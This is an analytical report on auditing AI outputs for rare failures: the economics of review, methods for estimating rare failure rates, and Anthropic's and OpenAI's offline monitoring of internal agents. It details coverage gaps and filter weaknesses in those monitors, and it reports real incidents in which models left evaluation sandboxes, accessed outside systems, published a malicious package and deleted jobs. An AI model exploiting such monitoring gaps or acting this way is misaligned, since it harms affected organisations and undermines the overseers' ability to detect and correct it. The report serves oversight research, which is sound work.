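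A company can also have a model check the flags before people review them. In Anthropic's earlier classifier, a fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower check with written reasoning cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In a million calls with a hundred incidents, the slower check would spare people about 81,000 false alarms and miss about ten more incidents. At $5 per human check, it would save about $39,000 for each additional incident missed. That is worthwhile if the incident is a careless but harmless command, but not if it is a wiped production server.

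### Is full review too expensive?

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies lack the means to monitor all their agents' actions. It cites the cost of storing detailed logs and the computing power and people needed to run automatic checks and judge the alerts.

Nobody will spend $5 million, let alone $600 million, to have people read a million outputs to find a hundred incidents. Even if models do the first reading, people may still have to check thousands of false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout.

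The argument about computing power is much weaker, at least for short outputs. At list prices, a 5,000-token reply from Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.05. Having Sonnet review the reply adds $0.012, or 24%, while having Haiku review it adds 1.2%. Anthropic has had a similar experience with its constitutional classifiers, which look for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased computing costs by 23.7%. The company later tried a classifier that reads each reply together with the request, which needed 50% more computing power than the first version. It then added a check that needs very little computing power because it reuses calculations the model made while writing its reply, and ran the classifier only on exchanges that this check flagged. The whole system now adds about 1% to computing costs. Srikumar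 and Nguyen themselves cite this drop as an example of engineering that most companies have yet to do.

For agents, the extra cost of review depends on how often the reviewer reads the transcript and how strong the reviewing model must be. In a price example from Anthropic, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. Reading all 65,000 tokens once and writing a 500-token verdict would add about 1% to that cost with Haiku, 23% with Sonnet and 47% with Opus. If only the strongest model can recognise the failure, or if the company needs a verdict at every step, full review could cost as much as the work itself.

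### When reading everything pays

Let *H* be the average harm that the company prevents by finding one incident, and *c* the full cost of one review, including any time people spend on flags. Reading one more random output prevents harm worth *H* × *p* × *s* on average, so it pays when

*H* × *p* × *s* > *c*.

This rule does not depend on coverage. If the first output is worth reading, so is the last, and the company should review everything. Otherwise, the company loses money on a sample of any size, unless it gains something else from the sample, such as an estimate of the failure rate or a clue to a common cause. Partial coverage can make sense when a single fix would prevent all later incidents, because finding the first failure is then worth far more than finding the rest.

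Suppose an agent makes changes to customers' databases, and checking each change takes a person five minutes, which costs $5. One change in ten thousand destroys data, and the company avoids a $200,000 loss if somebody notices while a backup still exists. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad changes, each check prevents an average loss of $200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9, or $18, so it is worth checking every change. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, each check prevents an average loss of $2.72, which is less than the check costs.

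Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose in one of ten thousand replies. Most users who get a wrong dose come to no harm, but a few are badly hurt, so warning a user in time prevents $1,000 of harm on average. Human review of every reply would prevent 9 cents of harm per reply, far less than it costs. A Haiku review with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate costs 5.1 cents per reply, nearly all of it for people to check the flags, so the company should have the model read every reply. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, the cost would rise to 15 cents per reply, more than the value of the harm prevented.

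The rule needs a value for *p*, which may be what the company wants to find out. Because the benefit is proportional to *p*, the auditor can use the average of the rates she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks a rate of zero and a rate of one in ten thousand are equally likely, she should use one in twenty thousand, and the harm needed to justify full review is twice what it would be at one in ten thousand. For *H*, she should count only the harm that finding a failure can still prevent.

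Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and we can use the rule to decide which agents need full review. For the 200,000-token transcripts, suppose Haiku again has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and a person needs an hour to check each flag. Reviewing a transcript then costs about 71 cents, and full review is worth the money if finding an incident prevents more than about $7,900 of harm. An agent that wrongly clears a loan application in a compliance check could easily do that much harm, but a bad meeting summary rarely will.

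## Experiments on estimating rates too low to sample

To estimate a failure rate of one in ten thousand to within 20%, an auditor must review nearly a million outputs. A rate of one in ten million would take nearly a billion. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need fewer outputs. These methods all require access to the model, because the researchers run it repeatedly on chosen queries, alter it, or intervene while it generates text. Auditors can use them before a model's release or while it is in service to estimate how often it will fail, but not to find incidents in an existing log.

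### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A single harmless output is weak evidence that a query is safe, so Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the failure. They then use the largest probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest probability in a much bigger deployment.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the most dangerous has one in ten thousand (10^−4). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when we go from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000. If it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of 2.67, or a probability of about one in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have an exponent of 1.78,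 or a probability of about one in 60.

This is a power law in which the exponent for *n* queries is *C* × *n*^(−*k*), with *C* = 13.5 and *k* = 0.176 in the example. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They have theoretical grounds to expect this pattern, because the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces it.

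In their main experiment, the researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had trained them from would give users instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling any outputs. They calculated this for every query, so they knew the true values. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecasts were for 900 times as many queries as they were based on.

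The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

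The researchers also forecast the chance that a deployment of up to 500,000 queries would produce at least one output containing the instructions. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chance could be high even when each query was unlikely to produce the instructions, because many small probabilities add up.

A model can word useful instructions in many ways, so a fixed sentence is only a stand-in for them. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

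The researchers also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives its chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had led Claude to prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

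All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This held in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool. Real users may adapt to the model or find new uses for it, and the forecast will miss any trick that nobody used in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, which helps as long as use doesn't change. They did not check forecasts for deployments of millions or billions of queries, because finding the true values to compare against would have cost too much.

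Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take many outputs. Estimating a probability of one in ten thousand by repeated sampling takes as many outputs for a single query as it does for a whole log. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce that number.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the correction. Each output *y* gets the weight

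*w*(*y*) = (probability of *y* under the original model) / (probability of *y* under the altered model).

The sum of the failures' weights, divided by the number of draws, estimates the original failure rate. A targeted log audit weights outputs on the same principle, but here the researcher also changes what the model writes.

Suppose a model fails once in ten thousand outputs, always with the same wrong answer, and an altered version gives that answer one time in five. Each failure from the altered version has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. A batch of 1,000 draws contains about 200 failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in ten thousand. The standard error is about 6% of the rate, and plain sampling would need 2.5 million outputs to match it.

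Suppose the failures take two forms. In 100,000 outputs, the original model produces form A eight times and form B twice. The altered version produces A in a fifth of its outputs, but B only as often as the original does. About 98% of 1,000-output batches from the altered version will contain no B, and they will give an estimate of about 8 in 100,000, a fifth below the true rate of 10. In the other 2%, a single B with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 108 in 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate. If B had made up most of the original model's failures, nearly every batch would have missed most of the failure rate.

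*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* compares reweighting with another way of using the same failures. ALE derives its altered model from safety training. A developer who has fine-tuned a model to avoid a failure has the versions from before and after, and can compare the probabilities they give to each next token. Reversing the change in those probabilities, and continuing past the earlier version, makes the failure common.

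The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and programming tasks with a secure and an insecure solution. Starting from the original model, they moved in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. In one task, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed when they had moved the model 4.5 times as far as the fine-tuning had. The logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line from there back toward the fine-tuned model. If the rate fell to a fifth over each distance equal to the fine-tuning, it would drop from 12% to about 9 in 100,000 for the original model and 2 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned one.

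ALE estimates the slope of the line from the same batch, by averaging how quickly the probability of each failed output changes along the path. The line bends where nearly every output fails, so the researchers first run a scan to find a better point on the path to sample from. The scan measures only how far the altered model's outputs have moved from the original's, so nobody has to judge whether they are failures.

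Across 41 targets, 37 of these extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, which the researchers had measured separately by counting at least five failures per target. Some rates were below one in ten thousand. For the shorter tasks, ALE used about 3,600 draws per case, and about 1,000 of them had to be judged. An importance-sampling method that used a trial batch to choose its altered model needed about 4,000 draws per case, all of which had to be judged. ALE therefore saved mostly on judging. This matters little when a program can judge the code, but if a person judged the outputs at $5 each, ALE would save about $15,000 per case.

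For the longer tasks, the researchers also checked how many of the directly counted failures had the same code as a failure in the amplified batch. The five rarest targets were near one in ten thousand:

| True rate per 100,000 | Failures counted | Share also found in the amplified batch | ALE's extrapolation, divided by true rate | Reweighting, divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
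| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 18 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 29 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting gave an estimate about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, because it reflects only the variation among failures in the batch. An auditor who saw this interval would have been confident in a wrong estimate. She also couldn't have checked the share in the third column, which comes from the direct count she was trying to avoid.

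Extrapolation did much better in the first two rows, although five failures are too few to tell whether 0.86 is better than, say, 0.6. Its estimate was eight times too low in the third row, and five times too high for a more common failure, which had a rate of 3.9 in 1,000. Extrapolation also needs a fine-tuning step that changed how often the failure occurs, which a developer usually doesn't have for a failure that nobody has yet trained against.

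In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered model by adjusting the original model's weights to make the failure more likely. They use a training signal that improves gradually even before the first failure appears. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and it grows when a few outputs start to carry most of the weight in the estimate. Without the penalty, training tends to settle on a few easily found failures and neglect the rest.

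The researchers tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). They chose kinds of event whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. In the group that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for rates below one in ten million, with training included. With an 800-fold gain, estimating a rate of one in a hundred million takes about as much computation as estimating a rate of one in 125,000 by plain sampling.

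Each estimate needed only 128 draws from the trained GPT-2 model. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, but not to detect whether an update has halved the rate. Gains over plain sampling tend to be smaller for more common failures. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method, which steers a model's internal activations, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with rates near one in ten thousand.

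### Splitting promising partial outputs

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged and put more effort into outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt one such method from physical simulations. They start many outputs at once, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely each seems to end in the failure. They then copy outputs in the small groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from the large groups that seem harmless. Each group keeps its total weight, which its members share equally.

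Suppose 1,000 stories begin with a weight of 0.001 each, and after a few words 10 have turned dark. The researcher copies the dark ones until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. The other 990 are cut to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 1% of dark beginnings end in a toxic story, about five of the 500 dark ones will, and the estimated rate of toxic stories is 5 × 0.00002, or one in ten thousand. Without splitting, the ten dark stories would have produced a toxic one in about one of every ten runs of the experiment.

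Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the outputs are grouped, but a bad grouping can still make it erratic. If one of the 500 harmless-looking stories turned toxic at the last moment, the estimate in the example would be about twenty times too high.

Their rarest detailed test was a toxic continuation of a children's story by TinyStories-33M, a very small model, with an automatic classifier as the judge. They took the true rate from 1,048,576 plain draws, which gave 1.24 in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 draws, and they repeated it with 40 random seeds:

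| Basis for grouping | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations averaged over the story so far, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Internal activations at the latest token, then toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |

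The best setting was about as good as plain sampling with 31,000 draws, which would contain 0.4 toxic stories on average. It returned zero in only 2.9% of runs, compared with about 84% for plain sampling with the same 14,336 draws. But its standard deviation was larger than the rate, so a single run could easily be several times too low. Two of the other three settings were worse than plain sampling, and a user without the million reference draws might not know which setting to choose.

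Liu and colleagues report that their best setting's average differs from the reference rate by 4.2%. The true rate could be much further from that average, because the reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and so has a standard error of about 28%.

The method was also more accurate than two others on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. For three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates from 1,024 draws differed by 14% to 26% from the rates in 10,000 plain draws. Those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so even the lowest was 25 times the running example's rate of one in ten thousand.

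Splitting has a clear advantage when someone later broadens the definition of a failure. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after drawing the outputs, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Their splitting settings reused the same outputs and gave estimates within about 14% of the new rate. Two methods that had trained samplers to find the original failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely drawn the milder stories that now counted.

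The splitting method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* works on a model's internal activations instead of its text. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, five stages that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in 100,000. At each stage, the researchers keep the activations closest to producing the failure, copy them, and vary the copies slightly. The variations are based on a simplified approximation of real activations, so the estimate can be wrong if the approximation is poor. For one type of input, this made some estimates far too low.

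In these tests, a failure meant that the model's top choice for the next token, given a random input, was a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the failure rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Other researchers had earlier measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A rate of one in a billion would produce only about four failures in that many inputs, so the lowest measured rates are uncertain.

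The researchers compared their method with several others. Methods that search for inputs causing the failure often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of different activations usually overestimated the rate, especially for the rarest events. The splitting method was closer to the true rate on average, but its errors varied more from one token to another.

The best of these methods depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it. One common score, the Itakura-Saito loss, penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by 1.4. The method that overestimated did best on that score. On scores that treated the two errors about equally, splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer models, and at least as well as the main alternative for the two-layer model. The Itakura-Saito loss gives an estimate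 of zero an infinite penalty, so the researchers devised a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. A company would probably prefer the method that overestimates when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but not when choosing which of fifty minor faults to fix.

Weighted Ensemble and the activation method both rely on a measure of how close an unfinished case is to failure. ALE doesn't need one because it counts failures where they are common and extrapolates from there. The three studies used different models and failures, so their reported gains are not a basis for ranking the methods.

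### A common test with known answers

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested many earlier methods on the same tasks to see whether they could build a sampler that produces a model's rare failures often and in realistic proportions. Importance sampling needs such a sampler, because one that undersamples some kinds of failure gives bad estimates.

The researchers drew 50 million short replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, and used simple text patterns to label behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. From these they made 21 tasks with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Even the rarest behaviour occurred about 500 times, so they knew its true rate to within about 5% and had real examples for comparison.

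The baseline was simple fine-tuning, which samples from the original model until it has produced some examples of the behaviour, then trains it on them. No earlier training method clearly beat this. One scored slightly higher for realism at its largest budget, but by less than one standard error. Methods that only write a prompt or steer the model's activations used less compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and fine-tuning caught up with them after about a million.

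Xun and colleagues scored each sampler by its KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In one task, the target behavior was swearing in a reply about the meaning of "get sandbagged", which happens in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies. After 3.7 million runs, the fine-tuned sampler scored 3.1 for coverage, meaning it gave a typical real example about 1/22 of the probability it should have. The best prompt scored 25.1, or about one 80-billionth of that probability. Steering reached the maximum of 50, and the steered example printed in the paper is mostly gibberish.

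Even the fine-tuned sampler was an inefficient way to learn the rate. The swearing would have occurred about 200 times in 3.7 million plain draws, enough to estimate its rate to within about 7%. The sampler is more useful for producing further examples to study.

Xun and colleagues did not test Weighted Ensemble, ALE or Iterative Unalignment, so their results don't refute the gains reported for those methods. But they do weaken the comparison between Weighted Ensemble and its two rivals in the toxic-story test, one based on contrastive twist learning and the other on steering. *PosteriorBench* tested versions of both rivals, and neither sampled faithfully with little compute. In the toxic-story test, their estimates had standard deviations of 4.3 and 3.7 in 100,000, while plain sampling with the same number of draws would have had about 2.9. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence for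 Weighted Ensemble. However, *PosteriorBench* was harder for twist learning than the original tests, because it gave only yes-or-no labels instead of a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure.

Xun and colleagues defend yes-or-no labels because many real failures have no obvious halfway point. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. A method that relies on a gradual signal therefore needs someone to design one for each failure.

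The researchers also tested two behaviours closer to those an audit would look for: telling a user to kill themselves, and falsely claiming to have a human body. Replies could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and a language model judged them. The rates were 2.2 and 8.6 in ten thousand, higher than in many of the main tasks, yet every method did worse. Longer replies explain part of this, because small differences add up over more tokens. Even when explicitly instructed to tell users to kill themselves, the model did so in fewer than 10% of replies in every run, below the minimum the benchmark requires of a sampler. Fine-tuning was still ineffective within the budget the researchers allowed.

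## How much AI developers report reviewing

AI developers use their own models as agents for work such as writing code and running experiments, and some search the logs of that work for misconduct. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published anything about how they do this. Both rely mainly on offline monitoring, in which a language model reads the log after the agent has acted and flags whatever looks suspicious, and people review some of the flags.

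### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic described its monitoring system in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both then running on Claude Opus 4.6, covered most employees' use of the company's models. One reads only completions, which are what the model writes in response to one prompt, including any written reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually contains the record of the run so far.

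The share of traffic that the two monitors read depends on the scaffold, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and returns the results. The completion-only monitor reads every completion with written reasoning from the most common scaffolds, and 5% of other completions that have written reasoning and show signs of tool use. The second monitor reads 25% of exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and an extra 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads everything the first monitor flags.

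The rates were the same in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. By then the second monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic conceded that the 0.02% coverage was "not consistent". thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes a shortened version of Anthropic's description, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates in a table. The table gives 0.02% as the rate for all remaining traffic, but Anthropic describes it as an additional sample of all traffic, so it adds almost nothing where another rate already applies.

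Suppose each class of traffic contains 100 independent incidents, and the monitor recognises every incident it reads:

| Class of internal traffic | Share read | Chance of finding at least one | Incidents found, on average | Incidents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, common scaffolds | 100% | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Actions by agents, common scaffolds | 25% | over 99.9% | 25 | 11 |
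| Other completions with reasoning and tool use | 5% | 99.4% | 5 | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with tool use | 0.2% | 18% | 0.2 | about 1,500 |
| Extra sample of all traffic | 0.02% | 2% | 0.02 | about 15,000 |

If there were a hundred incidents, a 5% sample would almost certainly alert Anthropic to the problem, though about 95 of them would go unread. A 0.2% sample would miss all hundred about four times in five. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

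A sample of a fixed percentage is more likely to include a rare incident when the log is larger, so an outsider needs to know the number of exchanges in each class as well as the percentage reviewed. If one exchange in ten thousand is an incident, a class must contain about 15 million exchanges for a 0.2% sample to have a 95% chance of including an incident.

The table may also understate how much the second monitor sees, because it counts each exchange separately. If an agent does something wrong and then takes nine more actions, the bad action will normally still be in the prompt for each of those nine. A monitor that reviews 25% of exchanges then has ten chances to see the bad action, and will see it at least once 94% of the time. If the bad action comes at the very end of a run, the monitor has only one chance. Anthropic said in April that, because later prompts repeat earlier actions,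 the second monitor covered the majority of prompts from the most common scaffolds. In August, according to rud.is, roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reached that monitor at some point.

### Fifty trajectories a week

A person still has to review what a monitor flags. In April the completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The second monitor flagged 1%, but had flagged only 0.3% until Anthropic had it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

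Suppose the second monitor checks a million exchanges a week, and 100 of them are incidents. It would raise about 10,000 flags, at most 100 of them for real incidents. In the April system, another automatic stage discarded 95% of this monitor's flags, which would leave about 500. A summarising tool then showed a researcher about 30 transcripts a week. Even if both steps worked perfectly, the researcher would see at most about 30 of the 100 incidents.

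Anthropic's researchers review on the order of 50 trajectories (records of single agent runs) a week across both monitors. This weekly figure was the same in April and August, and it amounts to about 2,600 a year. If they drew those trajectories at random and one run in ten thousand contained an incident, they would have a 23% chance of finding at least one incident in a year. The value of their review therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automatic stages select trajectories for them to read.

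The automatic stages filter out some real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. The system did find several of the model's most important dangerous actions, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

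thezvi calculates from the August figures that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the true positives. If it discarded half of them at random, the chance of at least one incident reaching a person would fall from 99.4% to 92% in the 5% class, and from 18% to 9.5% in the 0.2% class. thezvi points out that random losses would be tolerable, but consistently discarding one kind of failure would be a serious problem. Researchers could then read fifty trajectories a week for years without seeing that kind.

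### OpenAI's figures

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Its monitor, which ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, read everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity, or one per 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories. This is not an incident rate, because many of the alerts were caused by staff testing the system, and the count excludes whatever the monitor missed.

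If the unread 0.1% were a random part of the traffic, it would contain, on average, 0.1% of the incidents. But it came mainly from custom and local setups, where agents may behave differently. If incidents were a hundred times as common there as elsewhere, the unread 0.1% would contain about 9% of them. A company that leaves out particular kinds of traffic can't assume that the share of incidents it finds matches the share of the log it reads.

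OpenAI's layered system of October 2026 also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic for closer review. As in the earlier screener example, a sample of that size can reveal a kind of failure the first layer misses, but it only slightly increases the share of incidents found.

Some workloads skip the first layer of review, so the chance of catching an incident in them depends only on the remaining review.

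### Stated and achieved coverage

Most published rates state how much a system is supposed to review. Faults and omissions can make actual coverage lower, sometimes for months before anyone notices.

From May 2025 to April 2026, workers at outside vendors that supply Anthropic with human feedback on its models used those models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. According to rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers who relied on those flags would have seen none, whether or not anyone had asked for anything dangerous.

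Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read what these people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. Anthropic could still do a complete search because it had kept the transcripts, even though it had no earlier flags.

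An outside review at OpenAI found that about a tenth of the coding traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed. With a gap of that size, a review meant to cover all traffic would miss about a tenth of the incidents if they were spread evenly, and more if they were concentrated in the missing traffic.

Anthropic's stated coverage has also changed. In April its offline monitoring left out reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks) and most evaluations. Training had its own monitors, and Anthropic logged most of the rest for later investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after the evaluation incidents, announced new controls on high-risk evaluations and training. It also reported that the company had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic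 usage".

The announcement gives no sampling rates for the added traffic. The company has previously described traffic as covered when its monitor read one exchange in 500. If the new traffic contains 100 incidents, the chance of reading at least one is 18% at that rate and 100% if the monitor reads everything. The expansion is an improvement either way, but outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is.

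### Sensitivity on real traffic

All these calculations assume that the monitor detects a failure whenever it reviews one. Anthropic has mostly tested this on staged examples. In April the completion-only monitor flagged 96% of the transcripts in one set of staged sabotage attempts, but only 72% of single completions in which a model played a misaligned character.

At 72% sensitivity, reading every completion from the common scaffolds would catch 72 of every 100 incidents. If the second monitor read a random quarter of the other 28 and recognised every incident it read, the total would rise to 79, before any losses at the second stage. The 72% and 96% figures come from staged incidents, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, so neither figure measures sensitivity on internal traffic.

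As a different kind of evidence, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If employees reported only the 10 most conspicuous of 100 incidents, a monitor that flagged all 10 could still have missed the other 90.

GovAI also criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged attacks without reporting how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. Anthropic had tried to measure this by April, but with only five transcripts and for only one of the two monitors. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of staged attacks that reach a reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, the delay before detection, and the fraction of outputs monitored in each type of deployment. An outsider could then multiply coverage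 by sensitivity at each stage, though the result would apply to real attacks only if the staged ones resembled them.

People can look for missed incidents by reading outputs that the monitor passed. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that monitor training and score behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the models' scores, and they did not find many important misses. Suppose they read 600 transcripts (50 hours at five minutes each) and drew 200 of them at random. If none of those 200 contained a missed incident, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of missed incidents at 1.5% of transcripts, which is 150 times one in ten thousand.

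### When one detection is enough

Part of Anthropic's case for its monitoring can hold even if the monitoring misses most incidents. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises the August report's argument that a model that tries to do harm will probably try repeatedly, that many of its attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic will probably detect at least one and act on it. The argument applies to harm from internal use that the company can still reverse, so one timely detection may be enough.

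In April Anthropic gave a mathematical reason to expect repeated attempts. Suppose a model has many good opportunities to attack and decides independently each time whether to do so. If it attacks *m* times on average, the chance of exactly one attack is about *m* × e^(−*m*), which peaks at 37% when *m* is 1. So the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

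But more than half of that 63% consists of cases in which the model never attacks. When *m* is 1, the chances are 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more, so 58% of models that attack at all do so only once. That share is even higher when *m* is smaller. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again, though Anthropic also believes this for other reasons, including that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate so precisely.

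A small sample would also probably miss both of two attempts. On the common scaffolds, a monitor checks every completion. If it detects 72% of attempts and the two are independent, it would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one. In traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance would be at most 0.4%. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for its ordinary coding agents than for the rest of its internal traffic.

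Past incidents can't show how well the monitoring works, because the companies can count only the ones somebody found. In one case that rud.is describes, an agent outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had only read a confidential file, there would have been no missing jobs to alert anyone.

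## A case: what a small sample could have caught at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target's computers. In six of those runs, Claude reached the open internet and gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the six runs involved the same organisation.

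Anthropic found all three incidents the day after it began looking, but the earliest had gone unnoticed since April, about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed their incidents either. In one incident the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its July search.

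### One run in 23,500

Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, less than half the rate of one in ten thousand used so far. The first figure describes this set of runs, and there are several reasons not to treat it as the rate at which Claude does such things.

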